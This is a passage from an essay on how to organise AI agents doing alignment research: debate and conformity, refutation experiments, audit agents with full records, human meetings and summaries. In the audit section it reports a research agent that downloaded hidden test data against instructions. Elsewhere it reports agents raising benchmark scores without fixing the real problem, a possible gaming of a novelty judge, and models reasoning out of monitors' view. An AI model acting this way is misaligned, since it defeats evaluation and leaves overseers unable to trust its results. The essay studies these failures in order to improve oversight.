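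Freezing a paper keeps an agent from changing its explanation later, but if a score rises for some other reason, the original explanation will still look confirmed. The required sections don't include predicted scores. Agents could add an expected range for every benchmark and for the comparison model in a few lines. Such ranges would have put the surprise in the honesty project on record.

### Does debate correct errors or spread them?

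Letting agents argue until they agree is easy to set up, but the evidence for it is weak. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of a small model answer hard questions, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers twice. In some conditions, agents adopted the most common answer up to 85.5 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the team voted for a wrong answer on 32 per cent of problems even though at least one agent had the right one. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as having each copy reconsider alone, and was no more accurate.

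Larger models may debate better than these, which had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), among agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered it alone, 29 per cent switched to a peer's answer after seeing it without any reasoning. Some switches corrected mistakes and others introduced them, but the helpful switches outweighed the harmful ones when one of the peers was right. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites research by Choi and colleagues in which debate was no more accurate than answering separately when both used the same method to combine answers.

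Debate can therefore help when one agent already has the right answer and the others can recognise it. When a question is hard to supervise, agents may instead follow the majority or whoever speaks last. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), other agents adopted a misinformed agent's answer in 24 to 62 per cent of cases when it spoke last, but in at most 17 per cent when it spoke first. A developer could reduce both problems with little effort by having agents submit written verdicts before seeing the others', and by recording the minority's reasons.

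Telling an agent to object has a limited effect. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) gave pairs and trios of models 50 opinion questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Friendly models reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 per cent of replies, and hostile ones in 10 to 19 per cent. But even under hostile instructions, two copies of the same model mostly leaned towards agreement. They leaned towards disagreement in only 12 per cent of hostile replies, compared with 44 per cent for groups from different model families. In every arrangement, the models' final choices matched their first ones more than 90 per cent of the time.

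A change of mind on an opinion question is not necessarily an improvement, and Qian did not compare assigned critics with sincere ones, so it is unclear which would work better among agents. An objection from a colleague who normally approves of your work is a reason to worry even before anyone checks the argument. An agent told to object would have objected anyway, so its objection matters only if someone can check it. The same goes for objections from reviewers built on different models. These reviewers may raise different objections, but they still share many errors, so a panel's unanimous approval is less reassuring than its size suggests.

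### Experiments designed to make a claim fail

A critic can make an objection easier to check by turning it into an experiment. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that researchers who use agents should publish each claim with their best attempt to refute it. As a demonstration, they gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find a link between high vitamin D and fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both used defensible methods. The first reported a small but highly significant link (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

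The two results conflict less than they appear to. The first agent estimated that the depression score fell by 0.0045 points for each unit of vitamin D. The second agent's 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.0050 to a rise of 0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had failed to detect a link, but had not shown that none exists. Still, someone who read only one of the reports would probably have misjudged the strength of the evidence.

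Fa and Culjak argue that reanalysing old data can't settle such a question, and that researchers need new experiments that could distinguish between the explanations. Alignment researchers can do this more easily than epidemiologists, because they can often run a new experiment on a model overnight.

Yu and colleagues tested a related method called Popper, in which an agent runs experiments meant to refute its current hypothesis before it submits an answer. The table shows the share of correct answers without and with these experiments.

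| Model | Altered physical laws | Enzyme reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 47% → 54% | 64% → 75% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 38% → 44% | 88% → 70% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 67% → 67% | 69% → 68% |

The tests helped in three of the six cases, made little or no difference in two and did serious harm in one. Yu and colleagues do not explain the harm. A badly designed test may have led the agent to abandon a correct hypothesis, or the tests may have used up experiments it needed for something else. A failed test should therefore prompt a closer look, as it did among Dunbar's biologists, rather than automatic rejection of the hypothesis.

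In the honesty project, the developer asks an agent built on another company's model to refute the winning method. To check whether the training has only made the model's answers shorter, the agent tests the model on questions that need long answers, and the gain drops from 0.10 to 0.02. The agent could also withdraw or reverse some of the data to find out whether the original agents' conclusions followed the evidence. The main risk is that a refuting agent chooses tests that the claim will easily pass, so someone else should judge whether the claim could have failed them.

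### Auditors who can see the whole record

Reviewers can catch some errors only by comparing a paper with the work behind it. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) built a research system that saves every step, and they gave separate audit agents access to the record. They took 50 claims from one project and altered 25 to make the results look better. With this record, the best auditor scored 0.965, where 1 means finding every altered claim without a false alarm. Its score fell to 0.268 when it had only the final report.

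The layout of the record mattered too. The auditors did worse on two other research systems with less organised records. In one, all three audits missed that someone had removed from the report a warning about using the same data both to choose a model and to evaluate it. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour each to find planted errors in a paper. The four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 errors, and the four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25. The group with the agent also had the project's full records, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the agent and how much from the records. The experiment is a small version of the exercise that Bowkis and colleagues proposed, in which one team hides errors and another looks for them.

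An audit also found that the research agent had downloaded the hidden test data, against its instructions. The team went back to the last record from before the download, tightened the restrictions and continued from there. An auditor could have found the grader's update in the honesty project the same way, if the agents had saved the grader's version number with every score.

Auditors can catch claims that contradict the record, but they may find nothing wrong if the record itself is misleading. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes their written reasoning less reliable for oversight. Auditors should therefore rely mainly on code, data and repeated experiments. Mid-run check-ins can show them which parts of the work to examine more closely.

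### Meetings with people

Dunbar's recordings suggest that agents should regularly present their results to people who can question them. In the closest test, by Queen and colleagues, a scientist could question an audit agent about the work so far between rounds of research, then edit or replace the next hypothesis. When predicting how mutations affect proteins, the version with a scientist beat the autonomous one on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. Its predictions had a median correlation of 0.55 with the measurements, compared with 0.53 for the autonomous version. But each version ran only once, so the difference may have been due to chance.

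Meetings take up experts' time, which is scarce. They could also steer agents towards what senior people already believe, as Jim's questions did in the moth laboratory. One remedy is to let the most junior person ask the first question, before anyone knows what the head of the team thinks. In the honesty project, that person might ask why the model's answers have become so short.

### Protecting variety

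Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as the AI judge to screen out ordinary ideas. It searched the web, then rated how much each method would surprise a researcher who knew the literature. A method needed a rating above 60 out of 100 to pass. The winning methods' novelty ratings rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas for the same failures averaged 36 and 41.

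The unusual methods did at least as well as the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but their results in the behavioural audits were mixed. In those audits, the unusual method for sycophancy was barely safer than the untrained model. Each result comes from a single run. Agents could resubmit a rejected idea without limit, so they might learn to make an ordinary method sound surprising. It seems sensible to apply the rule to only some agents, and to judge their methods by tests they aren't trying to pass.

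Another option is to keep teams apart for a while. This is an inference from Zollman's models and from the jailbreak experiment in which teams with varied starting ideas soon converged, though those agents shared a leaderboard from the start. A developer could test this option by repeating the experiment with the leaderboard hidden until each agent had tried several methods. Showing agents fewer of each other's results may not be enough to prevent convergence, since agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment conformed strongly even when each saw only two others' answers.

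Separate teams will repeat each other's failures, and the slower team may spend days on a problem the other has already solved. In the honesty project, a second team working alone develops a method that gains only 0.06, though the gain is the same for short and long answers. If the teams shared a leaderboard, the second team's agents would probably drop this method for the one that seems to gain 0.18. But both teams use the same grader, so keeping them apart would not expose the grader's error.

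### Choosing measures and interpreting surprises

People still make the choices that determine what a score means. Before Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark, they read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses, which is little work compared with the hundreds of experiments that may depend on it. The choice of benchmark matters because, in their experiments with a single benchmark, agents raised the score without fixing the wider problem. Rereading a few answers at the end of the honesty project would have shown how short they had become.

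In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), the alignment researcher David Africa argues that the main bottleneck is turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. In March 2026, Africa expected AI agents to take over nearly all well-specified technical work within 6 to 12 months, but not to replace this kind of judgement within 18 months. The evidence for the second forecast is thin, as Africa acknowledges, because few tests measure how well AI can formulate a question.

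In a project by Queen and colleagues, an astronomer steered agents that were developing models to estimate the distances of galaxies. Surprisingly, in the sixth round, a simple model that used only five measurements of brightness and colour did better than early models that also used images. The astronomer and the agents spent three rounds investigating, and the agents then introduced a design that combined the two kinds of data more successfully and became the basis of the final model. The published account doesn't separate the astronomer's ideas from the agents', so we can't tell whether agents working alone would have stopped to investigate.

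### Training people and testing agents on finished projects

Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people who mainly carry out experiments, and instead invest in senior researchers with good judgement. But they acquired much of that judgement by carrying out experiments. The physicists Collins studied learned to recognise a trustworthy measurement by working beside someone who already could. If agents do all the routine work, junior researchers may never get that practice.

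A developer could have junior researchers run some experiments by hand, predict the results of others and defend their interpretations at meetings. This would be slow and far more expensive than leaving the work to agents. It also might not be worth it, since agents may develop better judgement before the trainees do. But the training would be useful if they don't, or if people need to judge research by agents they can't fully trust.

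Finished projects could provide practice material. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, meeting records and code from a completed project, asking them to continue it, and comparing their work with people's. The project must have finished after the agents' training data ends. The same material could also train people. A trainee or a new agent could take over the honesty project at the point where the comparison model scored 0.68, and an examiner could see whether they investigated.

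Replaying a finished project lets evaluators compare an agent's work with a known outcome, which current alignment projects often lack. But the record shows only one route to that outcome, and an agent that chose a better route might score lower for it. Finished projects also tend to be ones in which someone eventually found the answer, so a good result is weaker evidence of how the agent would do on questions that stay open.

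### Short summaries of large bodies of work

Agents can write more papers than people can read. Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent should periodically produce a few new pieces of research that capture what a large collection of papers has established. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the accuracy of its predictions would measure how well the new pieces summarize the collection. People would have less to read, and an overall safety assessment would have fewer overlapping results to combine.

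This scoring rule could favour the same loss of detail that Latour and Woolgar described. An agent could predict most of the honesty project's conclusions from the statement that the second team's method slightly improves honesty on answers of any length. A summary could therefore score well without mentioning the grader's update, and its readers would not learn that changing the grader can move a score by 0.08. Developers could also score a summary on how well it helps a reader predict the entries in the log of unexplained results. But if every paper assumes that the model can't recognise an honesty test, an accurate summary will repeat that assumption, and someone will still have to ask whether it is true.
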